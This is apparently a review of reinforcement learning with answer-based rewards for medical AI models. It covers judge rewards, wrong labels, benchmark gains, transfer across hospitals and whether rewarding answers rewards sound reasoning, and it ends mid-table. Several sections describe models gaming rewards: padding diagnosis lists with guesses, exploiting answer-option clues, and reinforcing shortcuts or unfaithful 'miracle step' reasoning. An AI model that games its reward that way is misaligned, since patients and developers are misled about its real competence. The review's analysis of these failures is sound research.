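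Judges also make mistakes. For example, their preference between two answers can depend on which one comes first. When all the outputs in a group have the same reward, *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare pairs of them in both orders. The judge's preference affects the advantages only if it is the same both times.

Developers also have to decide how strict the reward should be. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares several ways of converting a judge's scores into rewards, using 6,000 outputs in groups of six. Under a pass-or-fail reward, only 21 outputs (0.35%) passed, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have contained no pass and given no learning signal. A reward proportional to the judge's score was above zero for 62.2% of the outputs. Partial credit gives the model something to learn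 from but rewards answers that would fail a strict check.

### A ranked list of possibilities

Doctors often work with a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the patient's condition. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained text-only models to write such lists and compared three rewards:

| Reward | Average list length | Correct answer in the list | Average score for rank |
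|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for an exact match anywhere in the list | 5.94 | 56.61% | 40.26% |
| 1 divided by the rank of the exact match | 16.97 | 61.60% | 44.89% |
| 1 divided by the rank, with a judge deciding what matches | 4.46 | 60.90% | 48.68% |

A language model judged the answers used to calculate both percentages. The rank score is 100% if a correct diagnosis is listed first, 50% if it is second and 33% if it is third.

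Neither exact-match reward depends on how many wrong diagnoses the list contains. Under the second rule, a correct diagnosis in third place earns a third of a point whether two or twenty others follow it, so adding guesses at the end can raise the reward but never lower it. Exact matching may also have encouraged the model to list several wordings of the same disease. With a judge, the lists were much shorter and the correct diagnosis tended to be nearer the top.

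*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a reward that is also higher for shorter lists of diagnoses. An adjustable setting favours broad exploration while the model is still gathering evidence, and can favour brevity later. But a doctor may list an unlikely disease because missing it would be dangerous, and a reward for brevity discourages this if the reference contains only the final diagnosis.

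### A case on which experts disagree

Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues studied a modified set of exam questions with several valid answers and found that models could recognize valid answers even when they didn't choose the one in the key. Developers often remove such questions. For instance, Onyame and colleagues used GPT-4o to find questions with multiple valid answers and kept only questions with a single, unambiguous answer.

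Suppose three radiologists read the same X-ray, and two diagnose an effusion while the third diagnoses a thickened pleura (the lining around the lung). By the definition above, the case isn't verifiable unless something else settles it, such as a later scan. A developer could use the majority's diagnosis as the reference, but the reward would then measure agreement with two of the three radiologists.

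Developers could also give each diagnosis credit in proportion to its votes, so that effusion gets 2/3 of a point and thickening 1/3. Standard GRPO largely removes the effect of the split vote because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If three of six outputs name effusion and three name thickening, the mean reward is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if all three radiologists had agreed on effusion. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would preserve the smaller gap. But under either method, a model that must give one diagnosis receives the most reward by always naming the majority's choice. To reward an honest "probably effusion, possibly thickening", developers need a scoring rule for stated uncertainty or for lists.

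### When the reference is wrong

Large image datasets often take their labels from radiology reports because hospitals already have the reports. A program or language model extracts the findings each report mentions. It can misread "no effusion" as an effusion, treat "possible effusion" as certain, or miss that an effusion on the previous scan has since cleared. If the radiologist left out a finding, it can be wrongly labeled "absent". Even when the extraction is correct, the label records the radiologist's opinion, which may be mistaken.

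Li and colleagues built their CT questions from ReXGroundingCT, a dataset that links findings in free-text reports to regions of the scan. They took up to 20 slices from each case, so one mislabeled abnormality could appear in 20 training images.

A wrong label can reverse the training signal. In the earlier example, three outputs for the breathless patient chose B (effusion), two chose A (air around the lung) and one chose D. If the answer key wrongly lists A, the two A outputs get an advantage of +1.41 and the other four get −0.71. Training then reinforces the invented collapse of the right lung and discourages the accurate description of the fluid.

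Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that a wrong label teaches the model an error only if the model can produce the wrong answer. They call such a label active. If no sampled output matches the wrong label, every answer is marked wrong and the model learns nothing from the group. An inactive label like this wastes computation but doesn't directly teach an error.

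Wasted groups can still reduce how much a model improves with training. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems, some with wrong labels that the model was unlikely to produce. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 24.8% before training. It rose to 44.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong, but only to 38.7% with 30% wrong and 36.1% with 50% wrong.

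Other evidence on wrong labels is mixed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that five newer algorithms, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, did no better than standard GRPO when half of the mathematics labels were wrong. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, describes GRPO as moderately robust because it makes no update when every answer in a group fails. This protection is weak for multiple-choice diagnosis because a model choosing among only four letters can easily match a wrong label, so most wrong labels still cause updates.

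The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. If the answer key mislabels one effusion in ten at random, "effusion" still earns the reward more often than any other answer to similar images, and the model can learn the right association. But if the labelling program always misreads a certain phrase, the model can learn to give the wrong diagnosis when it sees the image features that accompany that phrase.

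Yang and colleagues tried to correct labels during training. When the model's most common answer to a question stayed the same and became more frequent, they replaced the given label with it. With half of the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%. In medicine, however, a shortcut could also make a wrong answer stable and increasingly common, and the method would then replace a correct label with that answer.

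### Whole consultations

In *ResidencyRL*, a 2026 paper from Google, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemini 3.5 Flash on text-only consultations with simulated patients. The agent can exchange up to 60 messages with a patient, then submits a management plan and clinical notes as well as a ranked list of diagnoses.

The training set has about 57,000 generated cases. In one, a woman with swollen lips mentions "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if asked directly. The pill is lisinopril, which caused the swelling. In another 2,583 of the cases, patients behave in ways that test safety, such as playing down the symptoms of an emergency.

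Gemini 3.1 Pro grades each consultation against the case file. The main reward is

$$R_{\text{primary}} = 3\left(\tfrac{2}{9}r_{\text{diagnosis}} + \tfrac{3}{9}r_{\text{management}} + \tfrac{1}{9}r_{\text{communication}} + \tfrac{1}{9}r_{\text{notes}} + \tfrac{1}{9}r_{\text{history}} + \tfrac{1}{9}r_{\text{style}}\right)$$

Each $r$ runs from 0 to 1. The judge scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and the program converts that score to this scale. A list gets a 5 only if it is well ordered and includes the correct diagnosis and every alternative that would be dangerous to miss. It gets a 3 if it has the correct diagnosis but is incomplete or badly ordered, and a 1 if it misses the diagnosis and is otherwise poor or dangerous.

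Penalties of up to 3 points make the full range −3 to 3. A perfect diagnosis list adds only 0.67 points, while the agent loses 2 points for inventing part of the patient's history and 3 for recommending a harmful action. Unlike an answer-only reward, this one can therefore leave the agent with a net loss for a correct diagnosis that it reached unsafely.

On new cases from the same generator, the share of diagnosis lists scoring at least 4 rose from 86.4% to 88.4% for ordinary patients and from 81.0% to 88.0% in the safety tests. The rate of missed warning signs in the safety tests fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. These figures come from the same grading system that supplied the reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote and screened the training cases, including their correct diagnoses, so the same medical error could affect both those diagnoses and the grades. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that the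 automatic grader systematically favours the trained model.

Outside tests are therefore more informative. On AgentClinic, a separate set of simulated consultations, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on cases based on exam questions and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases based on hospital records. Neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.176 and p = 0.079).

Physicians compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model produced each one. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of pairs, its information gathering in 90.7%, and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0%. The clearest improvement was in how the agent questioned patients, which a reward for the final diagnosis alone would have encouraged only indirectly.

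## Accuracy: what the training has gained

The first medical models trained with an answer reward, in early 2025, gained more than 20 percentage points in accuracy. A similar stage of training added one or two points to two models from late 2026. The early teams started from a small general model that did little better than guessing on some medical questions. The later teams applied the reward to models that had already been through extensive medical training and answered most questions correctly.

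### The starting point: results from early 2025

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with two billion parameters, on 600 questions about MRI scans. They tested it on 300 other questions about MRI, 300 about CT and 300 about X-rays. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | MRI | CT | X-ray | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 30.25 | 26.00 | 27.08 |
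| Qwen2-VL-2B, untrained | 61.67 | 50.67 | 53.00 | 55.11 |
| After SFT | 94.00 | 54.33 | 34.00 | 60.78 |
| After GRPO | 95.33 | 70.33 | 69.00 | 78.22 |

Pan and colleagues print an SFT average of 59.44%, but their three SFT scores average 60.78%.

On MRI scans, the type used in training, GRPO beat SFT by four questions out of 300. On X-rays it led by 35 points, of which 16 came from GRPO improving on the untrained model and 19 from SFT falling below it. The GRPO-trained model also had a higher average accuracy than the untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, which averaged 67.22%, although the larger model did better on X-rays.

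Pan and colleagues asked the GRPO model to reason before answering but asked the other models for only the letter of their answer, so the table can't separate the effect of the training from that of the instructions. All the questions also came from the same pool of public datasets. The X-ray test therefore checked transfer to another type of image, but not to another source of data.

Lai and colleagues trained eight models from the same starting point, each on one type of image from OmniMedVQA, and tested every model on all eight types. Their headline accuracy of 69.91% is the average of these 64 results. Accuracy averaged about 96.7% on the type of image a model was trained on and about 66.1% on the other seven. The overall average was 54.07% for SFT and 38.11% for the untrained model. A variant trained to answer without reasoning averaged about 72.5%, higher than the headline figure.

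In a second experiment, a model trained only to name the type of image, such as X-ray or MRI, scored 55.43% on questions about disease, compared with 36.53% for the untrained model. Learning to tell an X-ray from an MRI scan teaches a model little about disease, so much of that 19-point gain probably came from getting better at answering multiple-choice questions in the required form. A model trained on disease questions scored 98.25% on test questions from the same collection.

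### ECGs from two hospitals

In the peer-reviewed ECG-R1 study, *Differentiating Ischemic From Nonischemic T-Wave Inversion Using a Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also started from Qwen2-VL-2B. They trained it to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Every ECG showed an inverted T wave, which can mean that the heart muscle is short of blood (ischemia) but also has harmless causes. The model received a picture of the ECG with some clinical text and answered yes or no. The correct answers came from a separate examination, coronary angiography, which uses X-rays to show the heart's arteries.

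One hospital provided 12,917 cases for training and testing, and a second provided 1,356 for testing only. Sensitivity is the share of ischemia cases that the model detected, and specificity is the share of cases without ischemia that it correctly identified as such.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | SFT | 68.52% | 64.12% | 72.58% |
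| Training hospital | GRPO | 75.21% | 82.55% | 68.43% |
| Second hospital | SFT | 61.45% | 58.20% | 64.45% |
| Second hospital | GRPO | 72.93% | 79.80% | 66.59% |

GRPO's lead was 6.69 points at the training hospital and 11.48 at the second one. This is better evidence of transfer than results on a different image type from the same pool of data, because the second hospital contributed no training data.

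At the training hospital, the model trained with GRPO detected more ischemia than the one trained with SFT but produced more false alarms. Cheng and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off that suits emergency care. But their reward scored missed cases and false alarms the same, so it did not favor higher sensitivity.

The untrained model scored 31.34% on this yes-or-no question, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so part of the improvement may come from learning to give a usable answer. Image-only networks reached at most 62.21%, which suggests that the clinical text helps, but Cheng and colleagues report no test with the text alone. They describe GRPO as a replacement for SFT in their methods section, but in the discussion they mention a reference model that had already gone through SFT on expert-checked reasoning. If the discussion is right, the GRPO model had both kinds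 of training.

### Smaller gains in 2026

Two recent projects report scores immediately before and after the reinforcement learning stage, which isolates that stage's contribution better than comparing the final model with an untrained one.

| Model | Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiMed2, 4 billion parameters (September) | 5 medical image benchmarks | 64.80% | 66.73% | 1.93 |
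| Sage-Med, 35 billion parameters (November) | 20 benchmarks, 14 of them with images | 62.02% | 63.03% | 1.01 |

*InfiMed2* improved on all five benchmarks. The largest gain, from 42.70% to 46.25%, was on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level exam questions with images. The smallest was on OmniMedVQA, where the model already scored 90.11%. A 27-billion-parameter version without reinforcement learning averaged 73.72%, and Google's general model Gemini-3-Pro averaged 77.15% on the same tests. At this stage, using a larger model improved accuracy much more than the answer reward did.

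*Sage-Med* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reported a gain of 1.01 points from a reinforcement learning stage that used GRPO. A program could check the answers to about 85% of the tasks in this stage, and a language model graded the rest. The developers also kept training the model on reference answers during this stage, so the answer reward may not account for the whole gain. Earlier medical pretraining and a first round of SFT had added 4.93 points.

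Methods without reinforcement learning can produce gains of this size. *MedEvo* (2026) reuses a model's failed attempts. A second model finds the first serious error in the reasoning and gives a hint, the original model rewrites everything from that point on, and SFT then trains it on the repaired versions. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 65.57% to 69.12% across seven benchmarks.

Progress in general models has also changed the baseline. In *InfiMed2*'s tests, Qwen3.5-4B scored 82.50% on OmniMedVQA with no added medical training. Lai and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-2B, also without added medical training, averaged 38.11% on questions from that collection, though the exact questions and prompts differed. *Sage-Med* compared 22 medical models with 29 general ones and found that the medical models averaged lower on 43 of 45 benchmarks.

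### One try or many

A higher score can mean that a model now answers questions that used to defeat it. It can also mean that the model now gives reliably an answer that it used to give only some of the time. To tell these apart, researchers ask the same question repeatedly. Accuracy@1 is the share of questions answered correctly on one try, and Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K tries is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, then

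$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

Suppose a test has two questions, and the model gets the first right half the time and the second 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is 30% and its average Pass@16 is about 91%. Training then raises the first probability to 95% and lowers the second to zero. Accuracy rises to 47.5%, but Pass@16 falls to 50% because the model now never gets the second question right.

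Sharpening is researchers' term for making a model more reliable on questions it can already sometimes answer correctly. Widening enables the model to answer new questions and raises Pass@K at large K. GRPO tends towards sharpening because it can reinforce only answers that the model already produces in its samples.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gives a Pass@16 of 99%. A high Pass@K therefore doesn't prove that a model can work out the answer, and a fall may simply mean that it has stopped guessing at random.

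### The MedMNIST experiments

Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues examined sharpening and widening in medical models in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (March 2026). They turned the labels of 12 MedMNIST tasks into multiple-choice questions and used 224-pixel-wide versions of the images. They compared the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the medical models OctoMed, trained with large-scale medical SFT, and QoQ-Med, which Dai and colleagues trained with their variant of GRPO.

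To test what the image encoders could distinguish, Jeddi and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output. With the general model's encoder, the classifier identified 96.19% of blood cells correctly. When the full model was asked to name the cells, it got only 13.16% right, about what guessing among the eight classes would give. The encoder had captured the differences between the cells, but the model didn't use them to answer correctly. After medical SFT, OctoMed got 76.00% right, while QoQ-Med got 13.95%.

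OctoMed was more accurate than the general model on a single try in all 12 tasks, and medical SFT also raised Pass@K. QoQ-Med beat the general model on five tasks and did worse on seven, often with a lower Pass@K. The two medical models differ in both data and training method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Jeddi and colleagues therefore ran their own reinforcement learning on three tasks, which used CT slices of organs, microscope images of tissue, and retinal scans. They trained one version from the general model and another from OctoMed. They used a consistency-aware variant of GRPO, which they expected to be more stable on small datasets. Because of this change, the results may not carry over exactly to standard GRPO.

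Accuracy on one try rose on the task used for training, but the starting Pass@16 limited the gain. Training on one view of the abdominal organs often helped with other views. It made little difference on a different type of image, and Pass@16 sometimes fell, especially when training started from the general model. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that SFT widens the range of questions a model can answer and that reinforcement learning mostly makes those answers more reliable.

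Experiments on text-only models partly support this. *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one try by 2.1 points, while its Pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. However, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning slightly lowered Pass@32 after SFT, but raised both Pass@32 and accuracy on one try when applied directly to a partly pretrained model. The suggested explanation is that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left reinforcement learning little to discover. Sharpening may therefore depend on the usual order of training as well as on the algorithm.

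Jeddi and colleagues tested the practical consequence by training OctoMed further with reinforcement learning on 8,000 PMC-VQA questions and comparing the resulting model with others on six benchmarks. One of these, labeled MMMU here, is the medical part of a college-level exam set.

| Model | Medical training | Average | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | PMC-VQA | MMMU | MedXpertQA-MM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
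| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None added | 56.47 | 68.00 | 74.00 | 65.00 | 53.00 | 55.29 | 23.50 |
| MedVLM-R1-2B | RL | 51.40 | 71.00 | 63.50 | 61.50 | 50.50 | 39.41 | 22.50 |
| Med-R1-2B | RL | 52.61 | 69.50 | 62.00 | 66.50 | 53.00 | 41.18 | 23.50 |
| MedVLThinker-7B | RL | 53.60 | 63.50 | 64.00 | 57.50 | 55.00 | 54.12 | 27.50 |
| QoQ-Med-7B | RL | 57.20 | 68.50 | 74.00 | 63.50 | 51.00 | 61.18 | 25.00 |
| OctoMed-7B | SFT | 62.16 | 84.00 | 79.00 | 63.00 | 55.50 | 56.47 | 35.00 |
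| OctoMed-7B with added RL | SFT, then RL | 64.82 | 88.00 | 79.00 | 65.50 | 59.00 | 62.94 | 34.50 |

The last average is calculated from the six scores; Jeddi and colleagues print 64.91. Three of the four models trained mainly with reinforcement learning score below the general model. MedVLM-R1 and Med-R1 score lower partly because they are smaller, as both were built from an older model with two billion parameters. MedVLThinker allows a fairer comparison because it has the same size and starting model as the general one, and it scores 2.87 points lower.

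Most scores in the table differ by multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per benchmark. QoQ-Med's lead of 0.73 points over the general model could therefore easily be chance. The table shows that a model can gain a lot on its developer's own test without a similar gain on other tests, but this isn't enough to conclude that reinforcement learning generally makes medical models worse.

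### Transfer to other hospitals' data

Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, found that GRPO could undo a gain in transfer. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, to list the abnormalities in chest X-rays. They first used SFT on 2,000 examples of reasoning written by Gemini 2.5, then GRPO on 1,000 more images, with a reward based on the overlap between the model's list and the correct one. They called the resulting model ChexReason.

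All the training images came from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. One test used 518 cases from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital dataset with the same 14 labels as the training data. The other covered nine categories and used 488 cases from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which were labeled by a different method. Scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Missed findings and false alarms both lower the score, and rare findings count as much as common ones.

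| Model | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B as released | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| After SFT | 0.282 | 0.299 |
| After SFT and GRPO (ChexReason) | 0.346 | 0.243 |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 0.755 | 0.297 |

GRPO raised the CheXpert score by 23% relative to SFT, but this only returned it to slightly below its level before SFT. For lung opacity (a white area in the lungs), the score fell from 0.748 to 0.161 with SFT and returned to 0.743 with GRPO. On the NIH data, GRPO erased the improvement from SFT. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model learned the CheXpert labelling conventions from the reward rather than skills that work across hospitals. Both test sets came from outside the training data, so the difference between them may lie more in the labels than in the hospital.

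As further evidence, they cite NV-Reason-CXR-3B, an NVIDIA model that Myronenko (2025) describes. It was also trained with SFT on radiologist-style reasoning and then GRPO, but on much more data. It scored 61% lower on the NIH data than on CheXpert, but on the NIH data it still beat the original MedGemma and nearly matched the best model. The two averages cover different sets of findings, so the 61% drop isn't a precise measure of lost ability.

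The benefit of SFT on the NIH data is also fragile, because more than four fifths of it came from one category, pneumothorax (air around the lung), where the score rose from 0 to 0.416. These results show that better scores under one set of labels may not carry over to another. They give weaker support to Berger and colleagues' broader suggestion that careful SFT may suit hospitals better than reinforcement learning.

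Other studies found that reinforcement learning transferred better than SFT to data not used in training. Dong and colleagues compared SFT with GSPO, a method closely related to GRPO, using the same data and an eight-billion-parameter model. On SLAKE, one of the training datasets, SFT reached 71.3% and GSPO 59.8%. On questions from OmniMedVQA, which they kept out of training, SFT scored 21.2% and GSPO 28.0%, compared with 25.6% for the model before this training.

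Most of that difference came from yes-or-no questions. On open-ended questions from OmniMedVQA, the two methods were nearly tied, at 22.9% and 22.8%. The correct answer to 93% of the yes-or-no questions was "no", and the SFT model's overall score implies that it got most of them wrong. GSPO therefore transferred better mainly because it avoided a systematic error on yes-or-no questions, not because it was better at identifying what an unfamiliar image showed.

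*Breaking Failure Cascades* also found that SFT before reinforcement learning helped on the datasets used for training but hurt on others, where the average fell from 28.94% to 25.05%. The content of the SFT examples doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Berger and colleagues, because Cheng and colleagues' SFT model also learned from written reasoning and still transferred less well than their GRPO model. Neither method consistently transferred better across these studies, so developers have to test transfer on data from the hospitals where they plan to use the model.

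### What a score shows about reasoning

A benchmark score measures how often a model's final answers match the answer key on a set of questions. If developers change only the training, a higher score is good evidence that the training improved those answers. But the improvement may come from any of the changes described above, including better use of the answer format, more consistent choices or closer agreement with a labelling convention.

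*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately models answer medical image questions without the evidence the questions are supposed to test. It used six collections of questions, including MedXpertQA-MM and the medical part of MMMU. Average accuracy across 13 model configurations was 62.63% with the full question, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options.

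The wording of the options accounts for some of this. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the options to remove this clue but kept the medical content, accuracy fell by 6.58 points. A model that relied on the clue could still have described the image convincingly before choosing the longest option.

An average over many benchmarks can also hide where reasoning helps. *Sage-Med* compared eight general models that reason before answering with 21 that don't. The reasoning models led by 9.62 points on medical reasoning tests but by only 0.54 points across 22 tests of image perception. The two groups contain different models, so this gap isn't purely an effect of reasoning. But in four pairs of Qwen3-VL models with the same underlying network and size, the reasoning versions also did better on medical knowledge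 and reasoning, and worse on general and specialized image questions.

If the answer key is right, a low score means that either the model's reasoning is failing or its answers don't follow from its reasoning. A right answer doesn't rule out either problem, because errors can cancel out and a lucky guess earns full marks.

Wang and colleagues selected and edited 1,000 questions to remove known shortcuts to the correct answer. On these questions, accuracy was 5.21% without the image and 12.33% with the options alone. A correct answer to one of them is therefore better evidence that the model used the image, but the finding named in its reasoning trace may still be false or may not have influenced the answer.

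## Does rewarding right answers also reward right reasoning?

GRPO's objective has no term for soundness, but an answer-only reward might still favour sound reasoning indirectly. The argument runs as follows:

1. Sound reasoning reaches the right diagnosis more often than unsound reasoning does.
2. GRPO makes more likely whatever tends to accompany a high reward.
3. Sound reasoning should therefore spread during training, even though nobody scores it.

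If this is correct, developers can get sound reasoning without paying experts to write it.

### The argument as a theorem

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned the argument into a theorem about GRPO. They count a chain of thought as correct if it is logically accurate and complete, which is close to soundness. Let $s$ be the share of sampled outputs with sound reasoning. Let $a$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $b$ the same chance for unsound reasoning. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is $m = sa + (1-s)b$, and in a large group the average advantages are

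$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-s\,(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence, is that $a$ is greater than $b$. They expect this to hold because language models learn strong logical tendencies from huge amounts of text. The second is that the group is large enough to give stable estimates and contains both right and wrong answers. Under these assumptions, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one, so Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning keeps rising during training.

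Advantages within a group always sum to zero, so if $a$ is greater than $b$, the signs are the same on average with the six outputs per question that Pan and colleagues used as with a large group. The result depends almost entirely on whether $a$ is greater than $b$.

The proof would also work if soundness were replaced with any other property that makes a right answer more likely, such as the use of a shortcut. The same formulas would then show that property becoming more common. Wen and colleagues make one such substitution, replacing "correct" with "long" to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs grew during training.

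### Three cases in numbers

Suppose half of a model's outputs use sound reasoning and the other half use a shortcut. The table shows what the formulas give in three cases, leaving out the format reward.

| Sound reasoning right | Shortcut right | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
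| 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.17 | +0.17 |

Rewarding the final diagnosis favors sound reasoning when sound reasoning is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 60%. Each right output has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, whatever the reasoning, so the average is +0.35 for sound outputs and −0.35 for shortcut outputs. Training still reinforces the six in ten shortcut outputs that are right, and the shortcut becomes less likely only because the negative advantages of its wrong outputs outweigh the positive ones.

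When sound reasoning and a shortcut each produce the expected answer letter 90% of the time, the reward favors neither. If sound reasoning succeeds 85% of the time and the shortcut 95%, GRPO discourages sound reasoning because it earns the reward less often.

### When a shortcut is more reliable than reasoning

A model that attempts a sound method, such as describing the image and then interpreting the findings, won't always carry it out correctly. These attempts can be right less often than a single-step shortcut, which has fewer chances to go wrong. For example, if a careful method takes five steps, each step succeeds 97% of the time and any error spoils the answer, the method succeeds only 86% of the time.

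Training can also favour shortcuts when the answer key contains systematic errors or the wording of the options gives away the answer. Where the labelling program got the key wrong, a shortcut that reproduces its mistake earns the reward and a sound reasoning trace does not.

One shortcut can spread even when unsound reasoning as a whole is unreliable. Suppose half of the outputs are sound and right 90% of the time, a quarter use a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, and a quarter are blind guesses that are right 25% of the time. Unsound outputs are then right 60% of the time on average, so the theorem's assumption holds and sound reasoning gets +0.35, as in the table. But the shortcut gets +0.46, and only the guesses get a negative value.

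Once training has removed the guesses, only the sound outputs and the shortcut remain. If they are still in a two-to-one ratio, the mean reward is about 0.92. Sound reasoning now scores below the mean, with an advantage of −0.06, while the shortcut has an advantage of +0.12. The share of sound reasoning can therefore rise early in training and fall later. Wen and colleagues conclude that it rises steadily, but this requires $a$ to stay above $b$ throughout training, and removing the worst unsound outputs raises $b$.

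Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail. They write that if a base model's biases happen to produce right answers through spurious correlations, training could reinforce incorrect reasoning. They suggest human feedback and guidance from examples the model did not generate itself as possible remedies.

### Sound reasoning has to appear before it can spread

GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, so the limit that Jeddi and colleagues observed for answers should apply to reasoning too. If one output in a thousand contains sound reasoning, about 0.6% of groups of six outputs will include any.

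Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed this problem one step at a time. Their model chooses among a fixed set of operations at each step and trains only on its successful outputs, a simpler method than GRPO. For each operation they define a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{the model uses the operation at this step})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{it does not})}$$

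Training makes the operation more likely at that step if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if $\rho$ is below 1. If the correct operation has a clear advantage at every step, the model learns the correct sequence, and the number of training rounds grows only with the square of the sequence's length. But $\rho$ depends on what the model does at its other steps, so in a weak model it can be below 1 even for the correct operation.

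Barzilai and colleagues show this with a small example. The model sees a 1 or a 2, with equal probability, and writes two more digits. Writing 1 twice always earns the reward. Writing 2 twice earns it only if the model saw a 1, and mixed pairs never earn it. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step. Starting with 1 then succeeds with probability $p$, while starting with 2 succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. Starting with 1, the correct first step, is therefore the better choice only if $p$ is above one third. A model that starts below that level learns to write 2 twice and stays at 50% accuracy, although it could have reached 100% by writing 1 twice.

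If a model describes an X-ray correctly but usually misinterprets its own description, the accurate description may lead to fewer right answers than a stock phrase that the model associates with a common disease. Rewarding the final diagnosis would then discourage accurate descriptions before the model has learned to interpret them.

A proof that rewarding only the final answer can teach step-by-step reasoning also depends on conditions. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a small network that has to find the end of a chain of linked points, a task that a network of fixed depth can't always solve in one step. Rewarded only for the final answer, the network learned to follow the chain link by link, and this method also worked on longer chains. However, the training data had to include enough easy examples that started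 near the end of a chain. Without them, learning became infeasible as the chains grew longer.

Medical multiple-choice questions often don't force a model to reason in this way. In Lai and colleagues' tests, a model that answered without reasoning scored higher on average than one that reasoned first. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found that, on text puzzles, rewarding only the answer rarely improved reasoning that started out vague or that the model didn't use to reach its answer. A little SFT beforehand helped. Wen and colleagues also expect that developers will often need SFT on good reasoning first.

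### How reasoning changed in practice

To test their theory, Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter language model before and after DAPO training on mathematics. They used CoT-Pass@K, their stricter version of Pass@K, which counts a success only if at least one of K outputs has a right answer and correct reasoning. A smaller language model judged the reasoning several times, and Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

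On the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions, the trained model led at every K up to 1,024, even though the untrained model caught up on ordinary Pass@K. The untrained model had often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier mathematics tests and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

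In their own training run, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. By then, most groups of sampled answers to these questions contained only correct answers, so the reward could no longer separate good reasoning from bad.

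In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no such improvement in a smaller mathematics model. As its accuracy rose, the share of its right answers that relied on flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%, so right answers with sound reasoning and those with flawed reasoning increased at the same rate. Ding and colleagues describe flawed reasoning as useful early in training, when the model can't yet produce fully correct solutions, but harmful to progress later. When they penalised it, accuracy improved more slowly at first but ended higher. The two studies used different models and judges, which may partly explain the disagreement.

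*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identified six recurring kinds of flawed reasoning behind right answers in a model trained with outcome rewards. In one kind, the "miracle step", the model reaches a crucial step or the final answer with no intelligible connection to what came before.

The closest evidence for models that read images comes from *Prioritizing the Best* by Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), who trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and tested it on mathematics and general questions with images. A language model judged whether each reasoning trace supported its answer.

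| | Before training | After answer-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|
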